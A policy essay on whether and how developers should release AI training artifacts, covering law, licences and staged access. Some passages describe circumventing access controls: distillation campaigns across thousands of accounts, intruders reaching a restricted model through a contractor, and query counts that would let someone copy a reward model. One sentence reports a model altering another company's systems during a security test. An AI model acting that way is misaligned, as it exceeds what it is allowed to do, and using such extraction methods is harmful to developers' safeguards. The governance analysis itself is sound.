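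*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how training code can produce uplift by getting more ability out of the same tasks. A failed attempt may include many good steps, and the method gives credit for them. For example, a model shopping online might find the right product but choose the wrong size, while another attempt reaches the same page and completes the purchase. RewardFlow links the two attempts at that page, so the first one receives credit for getting there. On simulated household tasks, a small Qwen model trained this way succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% under a standard method.

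Feng and colleagues published their code and answered that the question about safeguards didn't apply, because they were releasing code for training on benchmarks rather than a new pretrained model or a scraped dataset that needed controlled release. In their answer to the previous question, about effects on society, they acknowledged that the method could enable harmful automation or misuse of tools.

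Their answer on safeguards seems reasonable for a general method tested on shopping, household tasks, puzzles and search. But researchers releasing an environment for attacking software could point to the same list of examples. They might instead treat the tasks as data and answer differently, or describe their precautions elsewhere in the paper, as the ExploitGym team did in saying they used only patched flaws. One paper can't show how often authors answer this way.

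The NeurIPS checklist encourages release more than assessment. It includes a question about whether authors provide open access to their data and code. Reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. That exception covers many papers whose main product is an environment. NeurIPS could correct the imbalance by asking these papers' authors what someone could train with the release but not with existing public resources.

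### Principle, profit and risk

Supporters of full release argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, which societies shouldn't have to rent from a few companies. Xu and colleagues want outsiders to be able to trace every claim in their report to a released artifact, run the models independently, and keep control of their own data. They also want universities to train engineers who understand the whole process, which is difficult if students see only finished models. For them, openness covers weights, data, code, recipes and values. White and colleagues add that partial releases force people to trust developers' claims, because nobody else can reproduce the results.

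These arguments are strongest for research and accountability, and they don't depend on a model being the best available. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail other open-weight models. This weakens the case against publishing their training artifacts, because recipients usually have access to something better already. Publishing the same artifacts would carry more risk if a laboratory's models were ahead of everything public. The Apertus developers tested their models by hand before release, including for help with weapons and cyberattacks. These tests measured how the models respond to dangerous requests, but not how much their checkpoints or datasets would help someone build a different model.

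Critics can argue that commercial interest explains current practice better than principle or risk. Companies tend to publish artifacts that complement their products and withhold those that could help others replace them. All five types of artifact complement NVIDIA's processors. Moonshot's infrastructure code makes Kimi easier to run, but its training data would help competitors replace Kimi. Nearly every artifact from a company that sells access to a closed model would help competitors build a substitute.

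Developers do not seem to base their release decisions mainly on risk. If they did, they would publish a simulated spreadsheet program and hesitate over a collection of successful jailbreaks. NVIDIA has published both office tasks and a jailbreak environment, while the closed laboratories withhold even preference data from ordinary chats, which would help almost nobody cause harm. OpenAI also withheld the gpt-oss base checkpoints, which would probably have added little risk.

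Commercial interest does not explain every decision. Risk clearly influenced some, such as OpenAI's decision to test a maliciously trained version of gpt-oss before releasing the model. But the two motives often lead to the same decision, because the laboratories with the most capable models have the most to protect commercially, and their artifacts could also be the most useful for causing harm. Better evidence would come from decisions where the motives conflict, such as a closed laboratory giving away valuable but harmless training environments for office tasks, or NVIDIA withholding a hazardous environment that would help sell processors.

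## What laws, licences and company policies cover

The law leaves most of these decisions to developers. Legislators and regulators have written their rules for AI models, so the rules often cover base checkpoints, sometimes reward models, and hardly ever files of reasoning traces or sets of RL tasks. Licences and contracts can cover any of the five artifacts, but they bind only some of the people who end up with a copy.

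### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the model is free. It defines such a model as one with "significant generality" that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

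A large base checkpoint released alone almost certainly counts as a model, because it can generate text and pretraining usually takes far more than 10²³ operations. The guidelines don't cover this case directly, but under them a model remains the same model from the start of pretraining onwards. A developer that publishes its base first therefore puts the model on the market, and takes on the duties, at that point. If the finished model has already been released, the base is another version of the same model.

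Most intermediate checkpoints pass the test too. The Commission approximates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses about 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token, so training it on 20 trillion tokens took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training passed the 10²³ threshold after about 300 billion tokens, 1.5% of the way through, so only about the first dozen of the run's roughly 800 checkpoints would fall below it. However, the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university that publishes checkpoints purely for research may be exempt.

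The rules fit the other artifacts less well. The table shows how the rules seem to apply to each, including the summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish.

| Artifact | Does it count as a model? | What the model's public summary must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Base or intermediate checkpoint | Yes, above about 10²³ operations | The main sources of its training data |
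| Reasoning traces | No | Which models wrote them |
| Preference dataset | No | Which model judged, or a description of the human labelling |
| Reward model | Only if it writes text, and perhaps not then | Nothing specific |
| RL environment | No | At most, a general description of the tasks |

A reward model that only returns a score can't generate language, so it fails the test. NVIDIA's generative reward model can, and NVIDIA built it from a checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Commission would probably treat it as part of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

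Developers have to publish the summary when they put a model on the market, but not when they publish only a dataset. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, and applies to open-source models too. But the summary describes the data without releasing it. It gives the total amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so NVIDIA's 70 billion tokens of SFT data would not be identifiable from the total. A rival who reads the summary may learn which teacher model a developer used, but not the prompts, filters or traces.

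The summary is more useful for finding out who built on whose work. The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2 is far above that threshold. Cursor is probably a provider if it supplies Composer 2 in the EU, and would then have to name Kimi K2.5 in the summary.

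### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, charge nothing, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. It doesn't have to publish any other training artifacts.

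The exemption's conditions limit how a developer can control a checkpoint. The European Commission accepts a gated download that verifies users, as long as the gate doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It also accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. But a developer loses the exemption if it limits the licence to research, bans redistribution, or uses the gate to collect personal data for anything except security.

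The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Since the Commission counts every stage from pretraining onwards as the same model, the cybersecurity duty should cover an unreleased base checkpoint, but it doesn't name datasets or RL environments.

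The Commission's method of counting operations also leaves out much of what training artifacts contribute. A developer that generates traces privately must count the compute used to produce them, including any it discards, but a developer that trains on public traces doesn't count that compute. Nobody has to count the compute used to train a reward model or a distillation teacher. A small student model can therefore gain much of a large teacher's ability while its counted compute stays far below 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but only if it becomes aware of the model.

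Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

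### The United States

US federal policy has mostly concerned weights. The NTIA's 2024 report discusses several ways to limit access to them in its chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The government could require staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access as it evaluates the risks. It could also ban wide distribution, license the companies that receive weights, or decide who may run and fine-tune a model.

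The NTIA's main argument for restricting model weights was that it could keep dangerous biological models away from people who would misuse them. But the agency warned that restrictions would hinder safety research, push talent abroad, and achieve little if other countries published similar weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, an argument that could apply at least as well to a dataset or a written recipe. The NTIA recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting weights at that time.

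The government came closer to staged release in June 2026, but for AI services. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government asked one developer to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, and the developer did. An executive order that month had set up voluntary cooperation on frontier models, which led to a pre-release review of their cyber capabilities. The government hasn't published the review's rules, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that they cover only closed, "state-of-the-art" models.

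In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing a model's weights shouldn't excuse its developer from testing it. He points to Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently put it outside the government's review. The same argument applies to a base checkpoint from a closed model. If the review covers only the finished service, a developer could pass it and then publish a checkpoint that nobody outside the company has tested.

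Two states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the rough formula above, Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining used about a fifteenth of that. The law requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", and it treats making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. It would therefore cover a sufficiently large base checkpoint. It sets no similar requirement for traces, preference data or environments.

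The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went a little further, also covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That clause covered the student model but not the file of traces, and it excluded cheaper distillation, such as the $14 training run in *s1*. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so a developer should check the amended text before relying on the distillation clause.

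### US export controls

No general US export control on model weights is in force. A rule from January 2025 would have created one, but the new administration abandoned it that May. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it.

The government can still restrict a particular company by letter. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department ended the order on 30 June.

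The order had a weak legal basis because it treated using a model as exporting it. As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Customers' ability to distil the model from its answers is a weak reason to call access an export, because under the department's own rules potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The rules also don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled person could reverse-engineer the source code.

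These objections would be much weaker for training artifacts. The department has traditionally counted technology as released when the recipient gets an artifact of it, such as source code. Sending someone a checkpoint, an RL environment or an unpublished recipe fits that description well. The law also defines technology broadly, as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. The government would still need to control the item, by listing it or writing to the company.

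Publishing an artifact openly can take it outside these rules, which generally exempt technology and software that anyone can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A developer may therefore need a licence to give a controlled checkpoint to ten vetted foreign researchers who are forbidden to share it, but may not need one to post the same checkpoint for everybody. In this case, staged access is safer but carries more legal risk.

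MacCarthy reports that US officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones, and that NVIDIA and others then campaigned against the idea. The US security agencies' joint advisory on distillation doesn't create a legal duty.

### China

China is considering controls on open releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the meetings said participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials had discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. Such an offence could cover training data and recipes as well as weights.

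The report also describes a proposal from a meeting of Chinese legal experts that May. Developers would file a notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology. The most sensitive frontier models would stay private or be available only inside China. This resembles staged access, but access would depend on nationality as well as risk.

In October, China's government published a draft list of export controls that would ban exports of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the AI entries cover foundation models, agents, chip design and large computing clusters. Days later, an account linked to state television said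 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Open release may therefore continue, but with government approval.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the same account said the draft wouldn't restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs (connections that let other software use a model). Beijing would control transfers of the technology but not use of the service, whereas the June order to Anthropic restricted the service. Exporting a base checkpoint would clearly be a controlled transfer. A Chinese developer might also need permission to export a dataset of reasoning traces, even though a foreign customer could partly recreate it by using the service.

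### Company security commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a voluntary policy that requires stronger precautions as models become more capable. The security commitments in the 2025 versions concentrate on weights, because a thief who has them can run the model without the service's safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, a model above a certain capability level should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". A private base checkpoint consists of weights, so it should get the same protection if it comes from a covered model. The frameworks make no comparable commitment for datasets, RL environments or know-how, although ordinary company security presumably protects them.

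Some protections for weights would do little for other training artifacts. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them through a slow connection. A Nemotron 3 Ultra checkpoint, for example, is 1.1 terabytes. A thousand reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each would take up only about 40 megabytes and could leave unnoticed among ordinary traffic.

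The commitments also address theft more than voluntary release. The frameworks require tests before a company deploys a sufficiently capable model, but publishing a trace dataset or an environment isn't deploying a model. A company could follow its framework and still publish training data that helps others build a dangerous model. It could close this gap by requiring an uplift estimate before releasing any artifact from a model that its framework covers. The companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on one should check the latest version.

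### Licences and contracts

Contracts are the main legal restriction on distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. Some open-weight developers permit distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, and stated that people could use R1 to train other models. The legal status of a trace therefore depends on which model produced it and what that model's user agreed to.

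A ban in a service's terms binds the customer who accepted them, but doesn't automatically bind someone who later finds the customer's outputs on a public website. If DeepSeek got the OpenAI answers in its pretraining data from public web pages, as it said, OpenAI would struggle to enforce its terms against DeepSeek for those answers.

US copyright law requires a human author, so it probably doesn't protect text that a model wrote with little human input. A licence that relies on copyright can't impose conditions on material that copyright doesn't cover. Human-written preference data and expert-built tasks have stronger protection, at least for their wording and code.

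Developers have often had to combine licences designed for software with others designed for text. The Linux Foundation published OpenMDW in 2025 as a single licence for everything in a model release. It applies to models and "all related artifacts", including data, documentation and software, and places no restrictions on a model's outputs. It can therefore cover all five types of artifact, but only those the developer chooses to provide. It also can't override other people's rights, which matters for a coding environment built from hundreds of public repositories with their own licences.

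Even NVIDIA doesn't release everything under OpenMDW. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, it released the two specialist checkpoints under OpenMDW, but the SFT corpus and RL problems under a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the source. Anyone who builds on the whole release has to follow both licences. Neither forbids training a rival model, so the difference for recipients is mostly administrative.

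Private contracts can be much stricter. A developer can give a partner an environment on condition that the partner keeps it on approved machines, uses it to train only certain models and deletes it afterwards. The developer can also ask for audits and set a penalty for leaks. These terms are practical for a handful of partners, but a developer can't supervise thousands of anonymous downloaders this way.

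### What anyone can enforce after a copy has spread

The law can make copies of a published artifact harder to find and use, though it can't retrieve them all. If the Commission orders a developer to recall a model, for example, the developer can take down its own page and ask hosting sites to remove theirs.

MacCarthy argues that bans on dangerous open models could still work because most people depend on a few large companies to get and run them. A US ban could reach Hugging Face, which hosts the files, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computers to run them. Determined criminals might keep their copies, but ordinary companies would stop using a banned model. He accepts that the law can't easily reach computers and companies abroad, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on this.

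His argument is much stronger for large checkpoints than for the other artifacts. Someone who wants to use a trillion-weight base model needs a place to download terabytes of data and a cluster to run it on, so a ban could be enforced through several companies. A set of a thousand traces fits in a few emails, and training on it may take only a few processor-hours. A cloud company would have to inspect its customers' files to know that they were using it. An RL environment is often easy to copy but takes a lot of computing power to train with, so controlling that power would be more useful than controlling the file. An engineer who has read a published recipe can use it without keeping a file.

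Trade secret law can protect any of these artifacts, including know-how, as long as the developer keeps them secret and takes reasonable precautions. If someone steals an unpublished dataset, the developer can sue the thief and any company that knowingly uses the data. If the developer publishes the dataset, it gives up this protection permanently, even if it takes the dataset down the next day.

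## Choosing an access level for each artifact

A developer that doesn't want to publish an artifact permanently can still let some people use it, at one of six ordered levels of access. Under staged access, the developer starts different groups at different levels and adjusts each group's level as evidence comes in.

| Rung | What it prevents | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only: staff alone use the artifact | Any outside use, apart from theft and leaks | Nobody else can check the developer's claims or build on its work |
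| Named auditors: a few people examine it under contract | Wide copying | Everyone else has to trust auditors whom the developer usually chose |
| Secure setting: vetted researchers work on controlled machines, and someone checks what they take out | Copying in bulk | Applications, delays, and limited tools and computing power |
| Remote use: people send inputs and receive results | Direct copying and modification | They can't look inside, and the service may change or close |
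| Gated download: identified users accept terms and get a copy | Anonymous copying | Loss of privacy, restrictions on use and sometimes refusal |
| Open release: anyone gets a copy | Nothing | Only the cost of using the artifact |

A developer can reverse its decision on every rung except the last two, which give users their own copies.

The order of the access levels is only a rough guide to risk, because each level combines a kind of access with a group of people. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) treats the two as separate decisions. For example, a service that lets 50,000 customers query a reward model may reveal more of it than a secure room where ten researchers can inspect the weights.

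### From GPT-2 to structured access

The best-known staged release is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published a version with 124 million weights in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Four research institutions studied the larger versions early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell, for instance, found that each increase in size did less than the last to help the model's text pass as human.

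OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical skill, but no clear cases of anyone sharing malicious code. This helped persuade it to release the largest version.

The episode showed that a developer can use a delay for research, but not that the delay prevented harm. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage under any schedule. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to misuse the model. And OpenAI only partly controlled the delay. Students replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest version.

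OpenAI's schedule covered the weights but not every other artifact. In May, OpenAI published text generated by all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that researchers could train programs to detect such text. A developer today would recognize that this text could be used to train a copy of the withheld models. GPT-2's writing was probably too poor for this to matter, but a current model's outputs could be more useful to a rival than an early checkpoint.

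*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that GPT-2's release gave OpenAI little control. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. Under structured access, people use a system through an interface that the developer controls, without getting enough information to alter or rebuild it. The developer needs to set rules about who may use the system and for what, and to stop users from making a version without those rules.

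Shevlane prefers this approach mainly because partial disclosure can't separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot's weights but left out the code that made it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either couldn't run the chatbot or found substitute code online and could make it say anything.

Structured access suits some training artifacts better than others. A developer can let people run a checkpoint, a reward model or an RL environment and see the results without giving them the files. Reasoning traces and preference pairs are text to be read or trained on, so the nearest equivalent is to let people do both on the developer's machines.

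*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of release options from fully closed to fully open, and distinguishes components that help outsiders analyze a model's risks from those that help them replicate it. Training data can do both, so a preference dataset can be useful to both auditors and competitors. Solaiman also warns that developers may not be able to maintain an intermediate level of access. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

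*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that releasing an artifact doesn't ensure that people can use it. The paper estimates that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least $200,000 worth of processors. A university without that hardware may get more from remote access to a large checkpoint than from permission to download it.

Few developers of open models report trying staged access. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the documentation for any of the 16 open-weight models or model families they surveyed, although some developers may have used it without saying so.

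### Who gets in, and how long it takes

Biologists have made some of the most detailed proposals for restricting training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for data that could help an AI model design dangerous viruses.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
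| 1 | General genetic and protein data on viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and limits on volume |
| 2 | Data on how animal viruses reach new hosts or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and evade immunity | Approval of each use, in a secure setting |
| 4 | Data on variants in which those properties are enhanced | Screening in advance, in a secure setting |

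The proposal covers only new data, because data that is already public can't be withdrawn. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses that need testing, but they have some evidence that access to data matters. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. When other researchers fine-tuned it on those viruses' sequences, its predictions about them improved. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said that legitimate researchers should have such data, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

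For the two highest levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which medical researchers already use. In England's OpenSAFELY, for example, researchers send their code to a secure system that holds health records, and only checked results leave it. Bloomfield and colleagues would also check results for dangerous sequences and instructions, and stop researchers from exporting the weights of models they trained on high-hazard data.

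Waiting times are a serious weakness of existing controls. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. They would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from a University of Virginia author, notes that this exception would be hard to apply in the first days of an outbreak, when officials would have to lift the controls before anyone knew how serious it was.

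Some cybersecurity programs already give approved users more access. OpenAI's Daybreak, for example, makes its models less likely to refuse these users' security requests. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue, but only organizations can apply for Red, which includes specialized cyber models. The newest of those models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Users may not resell access or extend it to their own customers. OpenAI's overview of the program gives no deadline for decisions on applications.

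The checks on individuals are fairly strict. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they include a government ID and that users must sign in with a physical security key. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, the program isn't available in every region, and support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Withholding the explanation may help keep attackers from learning how to pass, but it leaves honest applicants little basis for an appeal.

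Outsiders can gain access to a restricted model even when its developer chooses users carefully, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group got in on launch day through a contractor's environment. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for that contractor, and the group guessed the model's location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor. The group reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. A developer that provides access through a remote service can still cut off intruders once it finds them.

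AI benchmarks offer a milder precedent. To download GPQA, a science test, users must promise not to post the questions online, where they might end up in training data. The ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, has stricter rules. Contestants submit programs that run without an internet connection on puzzles the contestants never see.

### Fitting the rungs to the artifacts

**Reward models** suit remote use. An audit for political bias needs only queries, and testing 500 topics in both orders takes 1,000. Copying the model takes many more but is still possible, since about 40,000 answers would give someone a preference dataset the size of *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

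A limit of 500 queries a day would allow that in under three months, so the developer should limit the lifetime total. A cap of 3,000 would be enough for the audit while making a good copy much harder to train. The developer can also return only the preferred response. It could reserve exact scores and a generative reward model's written judgments for named auditors, because exact scores give a copier more to train on and written judgments give even more.

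**RL environments** can run on the owner's servers, with the grader hidden. This helps keep the models contained, which matters for hacking tasks, but users can still record the tasks and their own models' attempts. If an environment has 600 tasks, benchmarking a model with four attempts at each takes 2,400 attempts, while one training run with 64 attempts at each takes 38,400. A cap of 2,400 attempts would therefore permit testing and prevent most reinforcement learning.

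It wouldn't prevent fine-tuning. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, its 2,400 attempts include about 720 successes, more than the 486 that were enough to improve models in the CTF-Dojo study. The owner can make this harder by reporting only the overall score, so users don't learn which attempts succeeded. Alternatively, users could send their model to the owner, as ARC Prize contestants send their programs. The owner would then keep the transcripts as well, but a company with a valuable private model might not trust the owner with its weights.

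**Reasoning traces** that are too hazardous to publish can be kept in a secure setting. Researchers could work there to study how often a trace contradicts its final answer, or whether a monitoring program catches signs of cheating. They could take out statistics and short, checked excerpts. The checks have to be strict because a thousand good traces can be enough to train a student model. Any model trained on the traces should also stay in the secure setting, since it retains much of their value.

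**Preference datasets** often mix harmless material with a few items that are dangerous or private. The developer can remove those items, publish the rest, and give auditors the complete set. It should also publish how many items it removed and why. Otherwise, a researcher studying how the developer handles medical questions might not realize that the most revealing examples are missing. Removal works best when each dangerous item is harmful by itself, and less well when the remaining pairs can together teach the same dangerous skill.

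Developers can release **checkpoints** after a delay, but this helps only if something changes in the meantime. Auditors might use the time to attack the checkpoint with further training, and software companies might fix flaws that it could help people find. Competitors might also publish something as good, so that releasing the checkpoint would provide less uplift. The wait can take up most of a doctoral student's degree, though it matters very little to historians of a training run.

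Researchers can start work before they can download the weights. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer a program to analyze the weights, and the developer would run it and return the results. The developer could also run fine-tuning jobs that it had approved. Splitting the model, so that users hold some layers and the developer keeps the rest, is less proven. Casper and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that nobody yet knows how the difficulty depends on the model's size or how much of it is hidden.

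### A worked decision

In this example, the company and all the figures are invented. Larkfield sells access to a closed coding model and is considering releasing five artifacts. It has already run the comparisons recommended for each type.

- The base checkpoint cost $6 million to pretrain. After the same post-training, the best public base does almost as well.
- The 40,000 reasoning traces come from defensive security work. A student model trained on them scores 31 on a hacking test, compared with 22 for one trained on the best free traces and 20 for one trained on its own solutions.
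- The 60,000 preference pairs come from ordinary chats whose users agreed to publication. Labels from a public judge produce a model within half a point. Larkfield found 900 pairs with dangerous instructions or details about identifiable people.
- The reward model learned from biologists to tell working laboratory procedures from faulty ones, including hazardous procedures. It agrees with experts 84% of the time, and the best public judge agrees 61% of the time.
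- The RL environment has 600 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. Training on them raises an open-weight model's score on unfamiliar flaws by 12 points more than training on public tasks.

| | Base checkpoint | Security traces | Chat preferences | Biology reward model | Hacking environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | $300,000 | $400,000 and two months | $5,000 | $1.5 million and a year | $600,000 and six months |
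| Public substitutes | Several, almost as good | Free traces, 9 points behind | Public judges, almost as good | None close | Public tasks, 12 points behind |
| Hazard | Low, if it responds to attack like public bases | High | Low without the 900 pairs | Severe | High |
| Research value | High | Medium | High | Medium | High, for testing models |
| Chosen rung | Named auditors for three months, then open release | Secure setting | Open release without the 900 pairs | Named auditors | Remote use by vetted security teams |
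| Evidence that would change it | Up: a rival publishes a better base. Down: auditors draw out a dangerous skill that public bases lack | Up: free traces close the gap. Down: material that passed the checks improves a student | Down, before release only: a second search finds many more bad pairs | Up: training on reversed scores yields only nonsense. Down: auditors can extract working instructions | Up: public tasks train models as well. Down: usage looks like training |

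The checkpoint was by far the most expensive artifact to make, but Larkfield plans to publish it because outsiders already have something similar. The reward model is a much smaller file, but only auditors may use it.

Larkfield then has to check how its decisions affect one another. A security team whose model solves the hacking tasks remotely can keep the model's transcripts, which could substitute for the restricted traces. Larkfield therefore limits attempts and reports only total scores. It also trains the base checkpoint on the best public security data, since outsiders will be able to do the same once they have the checkpoint. If the trained model is more dangerous than any public model with the same training, Larkfield shouldn't release the checkpoint on schedule.

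The company may have business reasons to be stricter. It could withhold the base checkpoint for another year to protect its lead. But it should give that as the reason, because the table doesn't support withholding the checkpoint on safety grounds. It should also set a schedule for repeating the comparisons, such as every three months, and name the person who can change an artifact's access level.

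### How staging fails

Some gates, like the one Xu and colleagues put on Apertus 1.5, do little more than record consent, and enforcing the terms is hard. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out that usually only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that doing so costs money. Larkfield would gain almost nothing by putting its security traces behind such a gate.

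A single recipient can undo a stricter access level by sharing the file. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. A developer can mark each copy differently to trace a leak, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the marks must survive editing and be hard to plant as false evidence against someone else.

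Announcing a schedule can also commit a developer to widening access, because users plan around the dates and the developer may continue unless it sees clear evidence of harm. Access to GPT-2 only ever widened. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening access, narrowing it and refusing release. Developers can realistically narrow access when users don't have copies. When OpenAI found a technical error in its identity checks for Daybreak Blue, for example, it removed access from the affected accounts and asked those users to apply again. Developers should therefore require much stronger evidence before allowing downloads than before admitting another group to a remote service.

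Remote access doesn't protect an artifact if people can make enough queries to copy it, and limits on individual accounts may not stop them. Anthropic alleged distillation campaigns that used 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A developer needs to link accounts that belong to the same organization and look for similar queries across them. If an artifact is hazardous enough, the developer should give access only to people whose identity it has verified.

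### Does vetting favor rich institutions?

A university with lawyers, a security office and well-known professors can pass an access check more easily than an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country. Daybreak's Red tier accepts no applications from individuals. OpenAI's GPT-2 report warned that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power. Access can also affect what people publish, since auditors may worry that they will lose access if their report is unflattering.

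Better procedures can reduce these problems. The GPT-2 report suggested vetting people once for several models, instead of negotiating each agreement separately. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls for clear criteria that developers apply consistently. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money for secure research environments so that small laboratories can use them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, which would give auditors less reason to fear the developer.

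Shevlane also questions whether open release distributes power as widely as its supporters hope. It gives everyone the freedom to use a technology but no say in how other people use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may benefit most. This is a good argument about surveillance software, for instance, which employers can use on staff much more easily than the reverse. The argument is weaker for a preference dataset or a small checkpoint, which a student can study on modest hardware and use to check a powerful company's claims.

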